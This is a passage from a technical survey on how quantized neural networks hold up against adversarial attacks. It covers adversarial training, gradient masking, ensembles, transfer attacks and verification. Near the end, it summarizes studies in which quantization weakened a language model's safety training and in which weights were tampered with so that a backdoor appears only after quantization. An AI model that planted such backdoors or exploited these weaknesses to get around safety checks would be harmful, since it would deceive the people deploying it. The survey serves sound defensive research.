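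The benefit was less consistent in the reimplementation. On CIFAR-10, with 8-bit weights and 4-bit activations, the penalty raised a VGG-like network's accuracy from 79.1% to 86.3% but lowered a ResNet-18's from 85.5% to 83.3%. On ImageNet, it slightly lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy at every precision tested. Alizadeh and colleagues had better results with a penalty on the L1 norm of the loss gradient. Rounding changes each value by at most half a step, but the L2 norm of these changes over n values grows with √n, so limiting how much a network stretches L2 distances gives little protection when n is large.

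## Adversarial training and ensembles of quantized networks

On color images, ordinarily trained quantized networks keep almost no accuracy at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 once an attack gets around gradient masking. Adversarial training provides some lasting robustness, and low precision could be useful if it added to this. But in the test with the widest range of attacks, binary weights reduced that robustness.

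Gupta and Ajanthan trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD examples at a budget of 8/255. One network had full precision. The other three had binary weights, each trained with a different method (BinaryConnect, GD-tanh or MD-tanh-S), and full-precision activations. At the same budget, the accuracies were:

| Attack | Full precision | BinaryConnect | GD-tanh | MD-tanh-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
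| PGD | 48.7% | 41.3% | 42.8% | 41.3% |
| PGD with Jacobian scaling | 47.2% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 40.8% |
| PGD with Hessian scaling | 48.5% | 39.3% | 42.3% | 40.7% |
| Brendel & Bethge | 48.4% | 40.1% | 42.9% | 40.7% |
| Auto-PGD with DLR loss | 49.0% | not reported | not reported | 40.9% |
| Square Attack | 54.1% | not reported | not reported | 46.7% |

Under the strongest attack on each network, binary weights lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points. Temperature scaling lowered accuracy under attack by at most two points, so saturation had only a small effect. The Square Attack was weaker than PGD, as expected when gradients are not masked. A badly chosen temperature weakened the attack more on these networks than on ordinary ones. With β fixed at 0.1, the full-precision network's accuracy under PGD rose from 48.7% to 61.3%.

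This mix of attacks is similar to AutoAttack, but Gupta and Ajanthan report each attack separately. Counting only the images classified correctly under every attack could give lower accuracy.

### Is the gap a matter of capacity?

A likely explanation is that binary weights reduce a network's capacity, meaning the range of functions it can learn. Adversarial training has to fit a whole neighborhood around each training image, which is harder than fitting the image alone. If so, rounding is simply a disadvantage. But the three binary networks differ by almost three points despite having the same architecture and precision, so part of the gap probably comes from the difficulty of finding good binary weights.

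If limited capacity causes the gap, adding filters to the binary network should close it. Galloway and colleagues saw this on MNIST, where their largest PGD-trained binarized network matched full precision under FGSM. A network that lacks capacity should also do worse on attacked training images, and its losses should shrink as the number of bits rises.

Li and colleagues varied the number of bits in both weights and activations, using ResNet-20, a much smaller network. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

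| Training | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | Full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, from scratch | 72.2 / 45.8% | 74.0 / 46.5% | 74.4 / 46.8% | 76.3 / 46.8% |
| Adversarial, starting from a robust network | 76.2 / 48.5% | 77.6 / 47.6% | 77.4 / 47.4% | 77.5 / 46.3% |
| Adversarial, starting from an ordinary network | 65.0 / 50.3% | 67.5 / 37.1% | 67.2 / 36.9% | 70.7 / 41.3% |
| Ordinary, starting from a robust network | 89.0 / 0.1% | 90.3 / 0.1% | 90.5 / 0.0% | 90.9 / 0.0% |

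In networks trained from scratch, reducing precision to 4 bits lowered clean accuracy by four points but accuracy under attack by only one. At 2 bits, adversarial training did not converge, although ordinary training from scratch reached 87% clean accuracy. Both results fit the capacity explanation, but the failure at 2 bits could also be an optimization problem.

A manufacturer who fine-tunes a robust network on ordinary images while quantizing it will remove almost all of the network's robustness (last row).

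The 50.3% accuracy under attack in the third row is hard to explain. It is the highest in the table, 13 points above the 6-bit network trained the same way, even though the third-row network has the lowest clean accuracy. Gradient masking is a possible cause, since Li and colleagues report only PGD results for these networks. Testing the networks with SPSA or transferred examples could help check this.

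Adversarial training does not protect against masking when masking weakens the attack used in training. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* gives an extreme case with k-winners-take-all, the activation function described earlier that makes a network's output discontinuous. Its inventors claimed 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training. An attack that averaged gradients over 20,000 random perturbations at each step reduced this to 0.16%. Networks with 1-bit activations, such as the DQ networks that Lin and colleagues trained adversarially, also have discontinuous outputs, so they may have the same weakness.

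### Cheaper training and recent work

Adversarial training is slow, and *Recti-Q* (2026), which deals with robot vision, objects that robust quantization-aware training also typically needs the full training set.

Li and colleagues found that distillation, which trains the quantized network to imitate a robust one, takes less computation because it needs no new adversarial examples. With 1% of the training data, an 8-bit network reached 77.9% clean accuracy and 45.7% accuracy under PGD attack. A 4-bit network reached 66.9% and 43.4%. *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning compressed networks on adversarial examples can make them about as robust as adversarially trained ones.

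The adversarial part of the training is essential. In *AERIAL*, quantization-aware training without it did not make the brain-signal classifiers more robust. Costa and Pinto found that training-based defenses still increased the average distance to the decision boundary after quantization to 8 or 16 bits, but input preprocessing did better against very small perturbations. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) addresses patch attacks, which change one region of an image by any amount, so its results do not carry over to attacks with small L∞ budgets.

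### Limiting the rounding error in the weights

Rounding a network's weights after adversarial training can greatly reduce its accuracy. Song and colleagues (2020) rounded the weights of an adversarially trained MNIST network to 3 bits, and its clean accuracy fell from 98.4% to 42.7%. They also found that combining adversarial training with quantization-aware training worked even worse, but they published no figures. Li and colleagues later made the combination work at 4 bits and above.

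Song and colleagues replaced adversarial training with feedback learning, which measures how close a trained network's decision boundaries are to the data and generates new examples to widen the margins. Wider margins should help against both rounding errors and attacks. A 3-bit CIFAR-10 network retrained this way kept 90.1% accuracy on clean images but only 5.9% under PGD attack.

They then changed the weights w in the network's last layers with a function borrowed from wireless communication:

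F(w) = sgn(w) · ln(1 + 255|w|) / ln(256)

This turns a weight of 0.01 into 0.23 and one of 0.5 into 0.88. Song and colleagues openly introduce it as a gradient masking method, and their results for the 3-bit network show the effect clearly:

| Attack on the 3-bit network | Without the mapping | With the mapping |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.9% | 86.9% |
| Strong FGSM | 28.7% | 90.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 21.3% | 23.1% |
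| Transferred strong FGSM | 52.4% | 51.7% |

The mapping blocked the attacks that use the gradient of the usual loss and made almost no difference to the others. It even raised the accuracy of an undefended full-precision network under strong FGSM from 10.6% to 94.9%. Larger weights in the last layer probably produce larger logits and saturate the softmax. If so, temperature scaling should undo most of the gain. Song and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.69% on CIFAR-10 over the ordinary quantized network, but averaging over attacks is misleading because an attacker needs only one attack that works.

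The layer-wise method that Song and colleagues published in 2021 keeps adversarial training but changes the rounding. It adds bits to each layer until the Lipschitz constants of the rounded weights and of the rounding error are within set limits. The limit for the rounded weights is 110% of the original layer's constant, and the limit for the rounding error is 0.3, or 1.5 in layers whose own constant is 3 or more. The method tries both evenly and logarithmically spaced levels and keeps whichever gives the smaller error.

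On CIFAR-10, this gave 4 bits to the first two layers and the last, 3 bits to twenty others and 2 bits to the remaining nine. The average is 2.8 bits per layer, slightly less than in the uniform 3-bit network, so the much higher clean accuracy did not come from using more bits overall.

The mixed network's slight lead over full precision under white-box PGD is weaker evidence. PGD left the same full-precision network with 66.8% accuracy in the 2020 paper and 46.8% in the 2021 paper, which shows how much the attack settings matter. On PGD examples generated from a separate model, the mixed network was less accurate than the full-precision network (75.7% compared with 80.6%). On MNIST, white-box PGD also reduced the mixed network's accuracy from 94.4% to 82.4%, so the method did not restore full robustness there.

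### EMPIR: a vote between precisions

*EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) starts from the claim that low-precision networks are more robust than full-precision ones but less accurate on clean images. To get both robustness and accuracy, it combines one full-precision network with two low-precision ones and takes a majority vote. On CIFAR-10, both low-precision networks have 2-bit activations, and one has 2-bit weights while the other has 4-bit weights. Together they add only (2 + 4)/32, or about 19%, to the storage needed for weights.

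Sen and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10 for all the attacks except Carlini-Wagner:

| Dataset | Network | Clean | Carlini-Wagner | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Full precision | 98.9% | 3.7% | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| MNIST | EMPIR | 98.9% | 86.7% | 67.1% | 18.6% | 17.5% | 47.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Full precision | 74.5% | 13.4% | 10.3% | 12.0% | 10.7% | 11.6% |
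| CIFAR-10 | EMPIR | 72.6% | 48.5% | 20.5% | 24.6% | 13.6% | 26.8% |

They emphasize the average gains of 42.6 points on MNIST and 15.2 on CIFAR-10. More than half of the CIFAR-10 gain comes from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which ran for only 50 iterations. The gain under PGD was three points. FGSM was also a stronger attack than the iterative BIM against the CIFAR-10 ensemble, which is a common warning sign of gradient masking.

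An average can even hide a drop in accuracy under one attack. When Sen and colleagues built the MNIST ensemble from FGSM-trained networks, its average accuracy rose from 47.5% to 51.2%, but its accuracy under PGD fell from 17.5% to 5.2%. They also write that EMPIR beats PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but they trained the comparison network with a perturbation budget of 0.3, almost ten times the usual one. That network's accuracy under PGD was only 8.5%, lower than the ordinary network's.

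### How a simpler loss defeated EMPIR

A majority vote has no useful gradient because it only counts predictions, so Sen and colleagues averaged the gradients of the members that had voted for the winning class. If the attack has fooled only one of the three members, that member drops out of the average, and the next attack step may accidentally make it predict the correct class again.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* used all three members at every step. It averaged their class probabilities,

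f̂(x) = (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + f₃(x)) / 3

and ran 100 steps of PGD on the usual loss for this average. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, less than a third of the budget at which EMPIR had kept 13.6%. EMPIR's own code already contained a BPDA-style substitute for the derivative of the rounding, so the attack did not need a new way through the quantizers. The original PGD attack had used 40 steps, so the extra steps may have helped as well as the new loss.

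The new loss doesn't match the ensemble's voting rule, because it averages the members' probabilities. If there are two classes, and two members give the wrong class a probability of 0.6 while the third gives the correct class 0.99, the vote is already wrong. The average still favors the correct class by 0.60 to 0.40, so the attack keeps changing an image that has already fooled the ensemble. A loss that matched the vote might make the attack stronger still. The result agrees with earlier work by He and colleagues, who attacked feature squeezing and also found that combining weak defenses did not produce a strong one.

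### An ensemble that can refuse to answer

Bernhard and colleagues require more agreement than a simple majority. Their ensemble has one full-precision network and four networks with 1- to 4-bit weights and activations. It predicts a class only if at least four networks agree for CIFAR-10, or all five for SVHN. On CIFAR-10, it made predictions for 87% of clean images, and 90% of those predictions were correct. It therefore classified about 78% of all clean images correctly, compared with 89% for the full-precision network alone.

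Bernhard and colleagues count an adversarial example as harmless if the ensemble abstains or answers correctly. On CIFAR-10, 60% of the Carlini-Wagner examples built on the full-precision member were harmless, compared with 44% for BIM and 41% for SPSA. At least four members gave the same wrong answer on the other 59% of the SPSA examples. The ensemble did better on SVHN, where about 80% or more of the examples from these three attacks were harmless.

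Each adversarial example targeted only one member of the ensemble, so the ensemble did not face an adaptive attack. Bernhard and colleagues concede that the defense is useless against an attacker who knows how the device implements the model. An obvious test, based on the attack on EMPIR, would be to choose one wrong class and raise its average probability across all five members. Requiring four or five members to agree makes the attack harder than a majority vote would, but the attacker can still use every member's gradient.

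### Switching precision at random

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *2-in-1 Accelerator*, use several precisions without running several networks. Their Random Precision Switch stores one set of weights and rounds it to a randomly chosen precision for each input. At every training step, the method

1. draws a precision from a fixed set and rounds the weights and activations to it;
2. builds adversarial examples for the rounded network with seven PGD steps;
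3. updates the weights on these examples, keeping separate batch normalization statistics for each precision.

Fu and colleagues report that their defense improves accuracy under attack by up to 24.48%. It relies on adversarial examples made for one precision often failing at another. In their tests, training and attacking a network at the same low precision notably lowered its accuracy, so the protection depends on the attacker not knowing which precision the network will use next.

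Their evidence for this premise comes from attacks that each target a single precision. An attacker who knows the set of precisions could instead average the gradients over all of them before each step, as in EOT. Random binarization has far too many possible networks to compute an exact average, but a set of ten precisions requires only ten gradients per step. This attack would resemble the one on EMPIR.

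Another randomized defense, which mixes each image with randomly chosen other images before classifying it, shows how much this can matter. Its inventors' adaptive attack averaged finished adversarial examples from separate PGD runs and left about 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* computed the gradient through the whole mixing process at each step and reduced accuracy to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same adversarially trained network without the defense.

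Random switching also gives an attacker more chances if the device accepts repeated attempts. An image that fools the network at only one of five equally likely precisions has a 20% chance of succeeding on a single attempt, but an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

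## Whether attacks transfer between precisions

Ensembles of several precisions and devices that switch precision at random work as defenses only if adversarial examples built for one precision fail at another. A manufacturer might also hope that quantizing a well-known network is enough to make it resist examples built on the full-precision original. Even if it does, the quantized network may not be robust, because a direct attack on it might still succeed.

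### Transfer from the full-precision original

Bernhard and colleagues built adversarial examples on a full-precision network and tried them on networks with 1- to 4-bit weights and activations. Each cell gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 and then on SVHN:

| Attack | Full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 / 96% | 79 / 89% | 87 / 95% | 88 / 95% | 88 / 95% |
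| FGSM | 12 / 29% | 58 / 63% | 41 / 54% | 40 / 54% | 40 / 53% |
| BIM | 7 / 5% | 64 / 71% | 32 / 54% | 38 / 55% | 26 / 53% |
| SPSA | 0 / 1% | 64 / 64% | 28 / 40% | 38 / 42% | 23 / 43% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3 / 2% | 64 / 59% | 38 / 26% | 41 / 27% | 32 / 23% |
| ZOO | 0 / 0% | 77 / 86% | 84 / 91% | 76 / 91% | 83 / 92% |

Every quantized network did better than the original, so quantization gives some protection. But an attacker would choose the attack that transfers best, and that attack left the 2- to 4-bit networks with only 23–38% accuracy. The fully binarized network kept 58% on CIFAR-10 and 59% on SVHN, although its clean accuracy was also lower. Between 2 and 4 bits, fewer bits did not consistently help.

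On CIFAR-10, 31% of the FGSM examples that fooled the full-precision network also fooled all four quantized networks. An attacker with such an example would not need to know the device's bit width.

### High-confidence examples transfer better

A Carlini-Wagner image made with a margin of κ = 0 lies just past the source network's decision boundary, so it may not fool another network whose boundary is slightly further away. For the transfer tests, Bernhard and colleagues therefore tried κ from 5 to 25 and reported the best result for each source network.

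On SVHN, the high-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples transferred well, leaving the 2- to 4-bit networks with 23–27% accuracy, about half their accuracy under BIM. On CIFAR-10, BIM and SPSA transferred slightly better than Carlini-Wagner to those networks. The high-confidence examples also changed at least one pixel value by an average of about 0.07 on CIFAR-10 and 0.11 on SVHN, whereas the three L∞ attacks (FGSM, BIM and SPSA) could not change any pixel value by more than 0.03.

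However, the size of the change does not fully explain whether examples transfer. ZOO minimizes a similar objective but used κ = 0, and its examples hardly transferred. Their average L2 distortion on the full-precision CIFAR-10 network was 0.72, not much less than the 0.82 for the transferred Carlini-Wagner examples.

Costa and Pinto found a similar pattern when they transferred examples from a full-precision CIFAR-10 network to its 16-bit and 8-bit versions. GeoDA is a black-box attack that, like DeepFool, looks for the nearest decision boundary:

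| Attack | Average L2 distortion | Full precision | 16 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.08 | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2) | 0.08 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 75.7% |
| GeoDA | 0.77 | 11.0% | 66.3% | 66.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L∞) | 0.26 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| AutoAttack | 0.17 | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |

GeoDA made the largest changes to the images but transferred poorly, probably because its adversarial images ended up close to the decision boundary. Costa and Pinto conclude that adversarial examples do not transfer well to quantized networks, but two of the attacks they tested transferred almost perfectly.

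### Quantization shift

Bernhard and colleagues propose two causes for the poor transfer. The first, which they call quantization shift, is that rounding can map two different values to the same level and so erase the difference that an adversarial example relies on.

Quantizing weights, like quantizing activations, can stop an attack from transferring. Suppose an input x has a weight of 0.20 for class A and 0.45 for class B. Raising x by 0.1 raises B's logit by 0.025 more than A's, which helps an attacker who wants the answer B. With 2-bit rounding, both weights become 0.33, so both logits rise by the same amount and the change to x no longer favors B.

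Rounding can also create a weakness that the original network lacks. If weights of 0.49 and 0.51 become 0.33 and 0.67, an input that barely mattered in the original network now matters a great deal. An attack on the original would not find this weakness, but a direct attack on the quantized network could.

The clearest evidence for quantization shift comes from very small perturbations. A distortion of 0.08, spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, is a root-mean-square change of 0.0014, or just over a third of a step on the 0–255 scale. Rounding the image back to 8 bits restores every value that changed by less than half a step. This probably explains much of the difference between the 16-bit and 8-bit networks under DeepFool. If so, the protection comes from the image format, and a full-precision network given 8-bit images would have it too.

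Costa and Pinto also transferred PGD examples with increasing perturbation limits. On CIFAR-10 and a set of coffee-plant images, the 16-bit networks lost accuracy at the same rate as the full-precision ones, while the 8-bit networks lost it in sudden drops. One would expect such drops if a perturbation has little effect until it crosses a rounding threshold.

Coarser input rounding reduces transfer further. *TREND* (2020) found very little transfer for networks with 1- or 2-bit inputs under both PGD and Carlini-Wagner, although transfer attacks still produced some adversarial examples.

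### Misaligned gradients

The second proposed cause is that the gradients of networks with different precisions point in different directions. Bernhard and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of their CIFAR-10 networks and found values fairly close to 0, so the gradients were nearly perpendicular. The values were lowest for the fully binarized network, which also had the poorest transfer.

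A low cosine similarity does not make a transferred attack useless. If the attacker takes a small step of length r along the source network's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

r · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where g is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. With a cosine of 0.1, the step achieves a tenth of what the best direction would. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.018, so the transferred step is still more than five times as effective as random noise.

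Costa and Pinto report a cosine of 0.00 between the gradients of the full-precision CIFAR-10 network and those of both quantized versions, which they had to convert back to floating point for the measurement. This is hard to reconcile with their AutoAttack results, because AutoAttack relies largely on gradients and its examples worked almost as well on the 8-bit network as on the original. Perpendicular gradients also seem implausible at 16 bits, where rounding changes the weights very little, and *AERIAL* measured a cosine of 0.998 for one 8-bit network. For the coffee network, the cosine was 0.99, but DeepFool examples left the 8-bit version with 40.6% accuracy, compared with 2.3% at full precision. Misaligned gradients therefore don't explain the transfer results for these networks.

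### Is rounding responsible?

Two full-precision networks trained separately also differ in their weights, gradients and decision boundaries, so some adversarial examples fail to transfer between them. Bernhard and colleagues quantized their networks during training but did not test a second full-precision network as a control, so some of the resistance in their table may have nothing to do with precision.

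Their other results support this suspicion. With only the weights rounded, the 2-bit and 4-bit CIFAR-10 networks were 33% and 27% accurate on transferred BIM examples. With the activations rounded too, they were 32% and 26% accurate. Rounding activations seems to have added protection mainly at 1 bit, where it raised accuracy from 28% to 64%.

Attacks transferred no better in the other direction. BIM examples built on the network with 4-bit weights and activations left the full-precision network with 32% accuracy, even though that network has no quantization that could round a perturbation away.

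Costa and Pinto, by contrast, rounded networks after training, so each quantized copy had nearly the same weights as its original. That may be why their strongest attacks transferred so well, though the networks' higher bit counts may also have contributed. A manufacturer who rounds a public network to 8 bits after training should therefore expect less protection than Bernhard and colleagues found.

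### Building or querying a quantized network

The protection lasts only as long as the attacker relies on the full-precision original. Bernhard and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows only the architecture could guess from the hardware that the network is quantized and train a quantized version. Their tables show how much this would help against the CIFAR-10 network with 4-bit weights and activations:

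| Network used to build the examples | BIM | SPSA | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 26% | 23% | 32% |
| 2-bit weights only | 20% | 25% | 19% |
| 2-bit weights and activations | 20% | 39% | 15% |
| 3-bit weights and activations | 33% | 34% | 18% |
| The target itself | 6% | 0% | 5% |

An attacker who guessed the wrong bit width and trained a 2-bit substitute could still reduce the target's accuracy to 15%, compared with a low of 23% using a full-precision substitute. The Carlini-Wagner examples from the 2-bit network had a slightly larger average L2 distortion (0.92 instead of 0.82). An attacker with access to the device's output scores would not need a substitute, since SPSA run directly on the target reduced its accuracy to 0%.

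A fully binarized network is a poor choice of substitute. BIM examples built on one left the 4-bit network with 86% accuracy, only two points below its clean accuracy. But BIM had failed on most images when attacking the binarized network itself, so many of these images were never adversarial.

### Eight-bit networks on microcontrollers

Many microcontrollers run 8-bit networks, and two studies have reached different conclusions about how safe these are. Their attackers have different information.

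Costa and Pinto tested three networks, one each for classifying CIFAR-10 images, detecting people (the Visual Wake Words dataset) and identifying coffee plant diseases. In their transfer tests, the attacker has the full-precision original. In the direct tests, the attacker queries the quantized network and sees either the class probabilities or only the predicted class. They conclude that 8-bit networks are generally more robust than 16-bit and full-precision ones.

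This conclusion depends heavily on the direct attacks. On the person detector, the L∞ Square Attack left 37.6% accuracy at full precision, 40.8% at 16 bits and 86.0% at 8 bits. Costa and Pinto chose the attack settings to push the full-precision network below chance, then reused them on the quantized versions. This favors the quantized networks, since attacking them might take different settings or more queries. The quantized networks did much worse against transferred attacks. AutoAttack examples built on the full-precision originals left the 8-bit person detector with 2.2% accuracy and the 8-bit coffee network with 9.5%. An attacker who has the original can therefore defeat all three networks without querying the device.

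The attacker in *Breaking TinyML* has temporary physical access to the device, can feed it digital images in place of the camera's signal, and can observe the predicted class, for instance from the voltage on an output pin. The attacker also has a large set of suitable unlabeled images and knows that the network uses 8-bit integers, but has no access to the original network or the class probabilities.

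The attack described earlier trains a substitute on the device's answers to 50,000 images. PGD examples generated on the substitute reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 40% at both precisions. The substitute starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 substitutes agreed with the target on about 83% of images. The queries would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the microcontroller, and the attacker needs to make them only once.

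On the person detector, the attack was much weaker:

| Person detector | Clean | Transferred FGSM | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.7% |
| Full precision | 86.5% | 75.5% | 74.4% |

The attack did about as much damage at full precision, so these results do not support the conclusion in *Breaking TinyML* that it exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. The argument for hardware specificity is that Costa and Pinto's attacks mostly did better than this one on full-precision networks, whereas ZOO and the Square Attack, which use the class probabilities, did worse than it on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network. Gradient masking on the 8-bit networks explains this without any hardware-specific weakness.

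The new attack reportedly beat ZOO and the Square Attack by more than 20 percentage points on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network, but this lead is also unreliable because the attacks used different perturbation sizes. The new attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.03, whereas the L∞ Square Attack used about 0.01. The Boundary attack and GeoDA, which see only the predicted class, did more damage to this network than the new attack, but they need thousands of queries per image. The comparison between precisions is fairer because it uses the same attack and budget. It shows no advantage for 8 bits, even against an attacker who sees only the predicted class.

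### Quantized language models

For language models, most of the evidence compares how quantized and original versions respond to the same altered prompts. *Smaller = Weaker?* tested twelve code-writing models with 350 million to 33 billion parameters. It altered the programming tasks in three ways: capitalizing random letters, replacing words with synonyms, and translating the text into German and back.

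For each alteration, the study divided the original model's drop in accuracy by the quantized model's drop. A ratio above 1 means the quantized model lost less accuracy. For example, if the original falls from 50% to 40% and the quantized model from 48% to 40%, the ratio is 10/8 = 1.25. The quantized model lost less accuracy in 51.59% of comparisons, the original in 42.86%, and the rest were ties.

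Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters often did better after quantization, while those with more than 7 billion often did worse. The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model never did better, but the 15-billion-parameter StarCoder model did in four of six comparisons.

The overall difference is small. The percentages correspond to 65 comparisons against 54, with 7 ties, and chance alone would often produce a split that uneven. The paper's conclusion gives a higher figure for quantized models, 59.72%, which matches the results on the MBPP tasks, where quantized models did better in 43 of 72 comparisons. On the HumanEval tasks, the originals did better more often.

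More importantly, nobody optimized these prompts to make the models fail, so the results are only weak evidence about robustness to an attacker.

Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, studied safety training instead, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. They compared the 16-bit version of Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, with quantized versions, using 300 prompts per test and another language model as the judge. With 4-bit integer weights, the model complied with 53.7% of deceptive requests, up from 42.7%, and fulfilled 19.0% of harmful requests, up from 14.7%. It followed almost as many ordinary, explicit instructions as before (82.3%, down from 83.3%).

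The increase in deception is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, but the increase for harmful requests is only about 1.4 standard errors. A second 4-bit method, AWQ, lowered that rate to 11.0%, so the effect may depend on how the weights are rounded as well as on the number of bits.

In a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters, 4-bit rounding raised the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled from 57% to 78%. But it also raised the share of repetitive and incoherent answers from 3% to 42%, which makes the judge's verdicts hard to interpret.

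Agnihotri and colleagues also tested inputs designed to affect only the 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B. On 426 requests not used to design them, these inputs raised harmful compliance only from 44.1% to 46.2% in the 4-bit version and lowered it from 35.9% to 32.6% in the 16-bit version, which widened the gap from 8.2 to 13.6 percentage points. The effect is modest, but it means a safety test of the original model can miss problems in the quantized one.

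### Tampering with the weights before quantization

All these attacks change the input to an honestly trained model. Another kind of attacker alters a model's weights before publishing it, so that the model behaves normally in full precision but misbehaves once someone quantizes it. This attacker doesn't need to control the model's inputs.

The choice of quantizer also affects whether a hidden behavior survives. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) measured this for tampering aimed at 8-bit quantization. On one translation model, the attack succeeded 84% of the time at 8 bits and 46% in a 4-bit format called NF4, but only 5% in two other 4-bit formats. On a second translation model, the attack nearly disappeared in all three 4-bit formats. Switching quantizers can therefore help, but not reliably.

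*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) proposes a defense that measures how quantization shifts a model's weights and subtracts that shift. This defense addresses only tampering, and a quantized network without hidden behavior can still be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

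## Proving the robustness of quantized networks

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A verifier gives a lower bound by trying to prove, for each correctly classified image, that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's prediction. Such a proof covers every attack within that budget, whether or not it uses gradients, so gradient masking cannot affect it.

Given enough time, an exact verifier either proves an image robust or returns an adversarial example. If time runs out first, the image remains undecided. Verified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. It is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, and the two are equal if no images remain undecided.

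### A neuron that counts

Binarized networks suit exact verification because each neuron only compares a count with a threshold. Suppose a neuron has three inputs, each +1 or −1, with weights +1, −1 and +1 and a bias of −0.5. It outputs +1 if

x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 0.5 ≥ 0

An input adds 1 to the sum if it has the same sign as its weight and subtracts 1 otherwise. If k inputs agree with their weights, the sum is k − (3 − k) = 2k − 3, so the neuron outputs +1 when k is at least 1.75. Since k is a whole number, at least two inputs must agree. Batch normalization only moves this threshold or reverses the comparison.

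The rule can be written as six logical clauses. Let a, b and c each mean that the corresponding input agrees with its weight, and let y mean that the output is +1. Three clauses make y true if any two of a, b and c are true (the first is "not a, or not b, or y"), and the other three make y false if any two are false.

For the input (+1, −1, +1), all three inputs agree and the output is +1. If the attacker may flip one input, at least two still agree, so no assignment of true and false can satisfy both the six clauses and the requirement that y be false. This contradiction proves robustness. If the attacker may flip two inputs, (−1, +1, +1) satisfies the clauses and the requirement, so it is an adversarial example.

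### From one neuron to a network

Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, translated whole networks into Boolean formulas. The outputs of each layer become the inputs of the next, and further clauses limit the perturbation and require the network to choose a wrong class. A SAT solver then searches for an assignment of the variables that satisfies the formula, which would correspond to an adversarial example. For neurons with hundreds of inputs, listing every combination would take far too many clauses, so the translation adds variables that keep a running count.

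Their network had 500 hidden neurons and rounded its input to one bit. The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. On 200 correctly classified digits with photographs in the background, a solver with five minutes per image gave these results:

| Budget (0–255 scale) | Proved robust | Adversarial example found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 53 | 9 |
| 3 | 21 | 98 | 81 |
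| 5 | 4 | 112 | 84 |

At a budget of 3, between 10.5% and 51% of these images are robust. The range is wide because the solver timed out on 81 of them.

### Integer programming as an attack

Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, wrote the attack as an integer program, which maximizes the target class's score minus the predicted class's score. Each neuron has a variable h that must be 0 or 1. If its weighted sum a lies between L and U, two constraints tie h to the sign of a:

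a ≤ U · h and a ≥ L · (1 − h)

In the three-input example, L is −3.5 and U is 2.5, so a sum of 0.5 rules out h = 0. But solvers begin by allowing h to be a fraction, so any h from 0.2 to 1 satisfies both constraints. Khalil and colleagues believe these loose constraints are largely why the method scales badly. On MNIST with a budget of 0.01, the solver took 27 seconds on average for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 777 seconds for two layers of 200. With larger budgets, most runs hit the 30-minute limit.

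They therefore developed a faster attack, IProp, which works backward from the last hidden layer. It picks a few neurons there whose outputs should change, finds outputs of the previous layer that would cause the change, and repeats this down to the image. Each step involves only one layer, so a solver can handle it in seconds. With three minutes per image, IProp fooled networks with up to 500 neurons per layer more often than iterative FGSM did in nearly every setting. FGSM relied on a straight-through estimator, whose smooth approximation of the network behaved very differently from the real one when they varied a single input. IProp can find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, but it cannot prove that none exist.

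### Measuring gradient masking exactly

*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) made exact verification fast enough to use on entire test sets. Its SAT solver handles the counting rule directly. In the example above, the solver sets the output to +1 as soon as two inputs agree, whatever the third is.

They also trained networks to be easy to verify, with mostly zero weights and low counting thresholds. The distribution of the zeros affects solving time. Ternary quantization left the convolutional layers of a small MNIST network dense, and the average solving time was 756 seconds. A learned mask with a similar total share of zeros reduced it to 0.002 seconds. On CIFAR-10, low thresholds made a larger network solvable in about 0.01 seconds per image but lowered its clean accuracy from 54% to 35%.

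With exact results available, Jia and Rinard could measure how much PGD overestimates robustness. They adversarially trained binarized CIFAR-10 networks with different stand-ins for the derivative of the sign function, and attacked each network using its own stand-in, at a budget of 8/255:

| Stand-in derivative | Clean | PGD | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 between −1 and 1, otherwise 0 | 35.4% | 22.8% | 11.1% |
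| Derivative of tanh | 38.8% | 25.0% | 14.7% |
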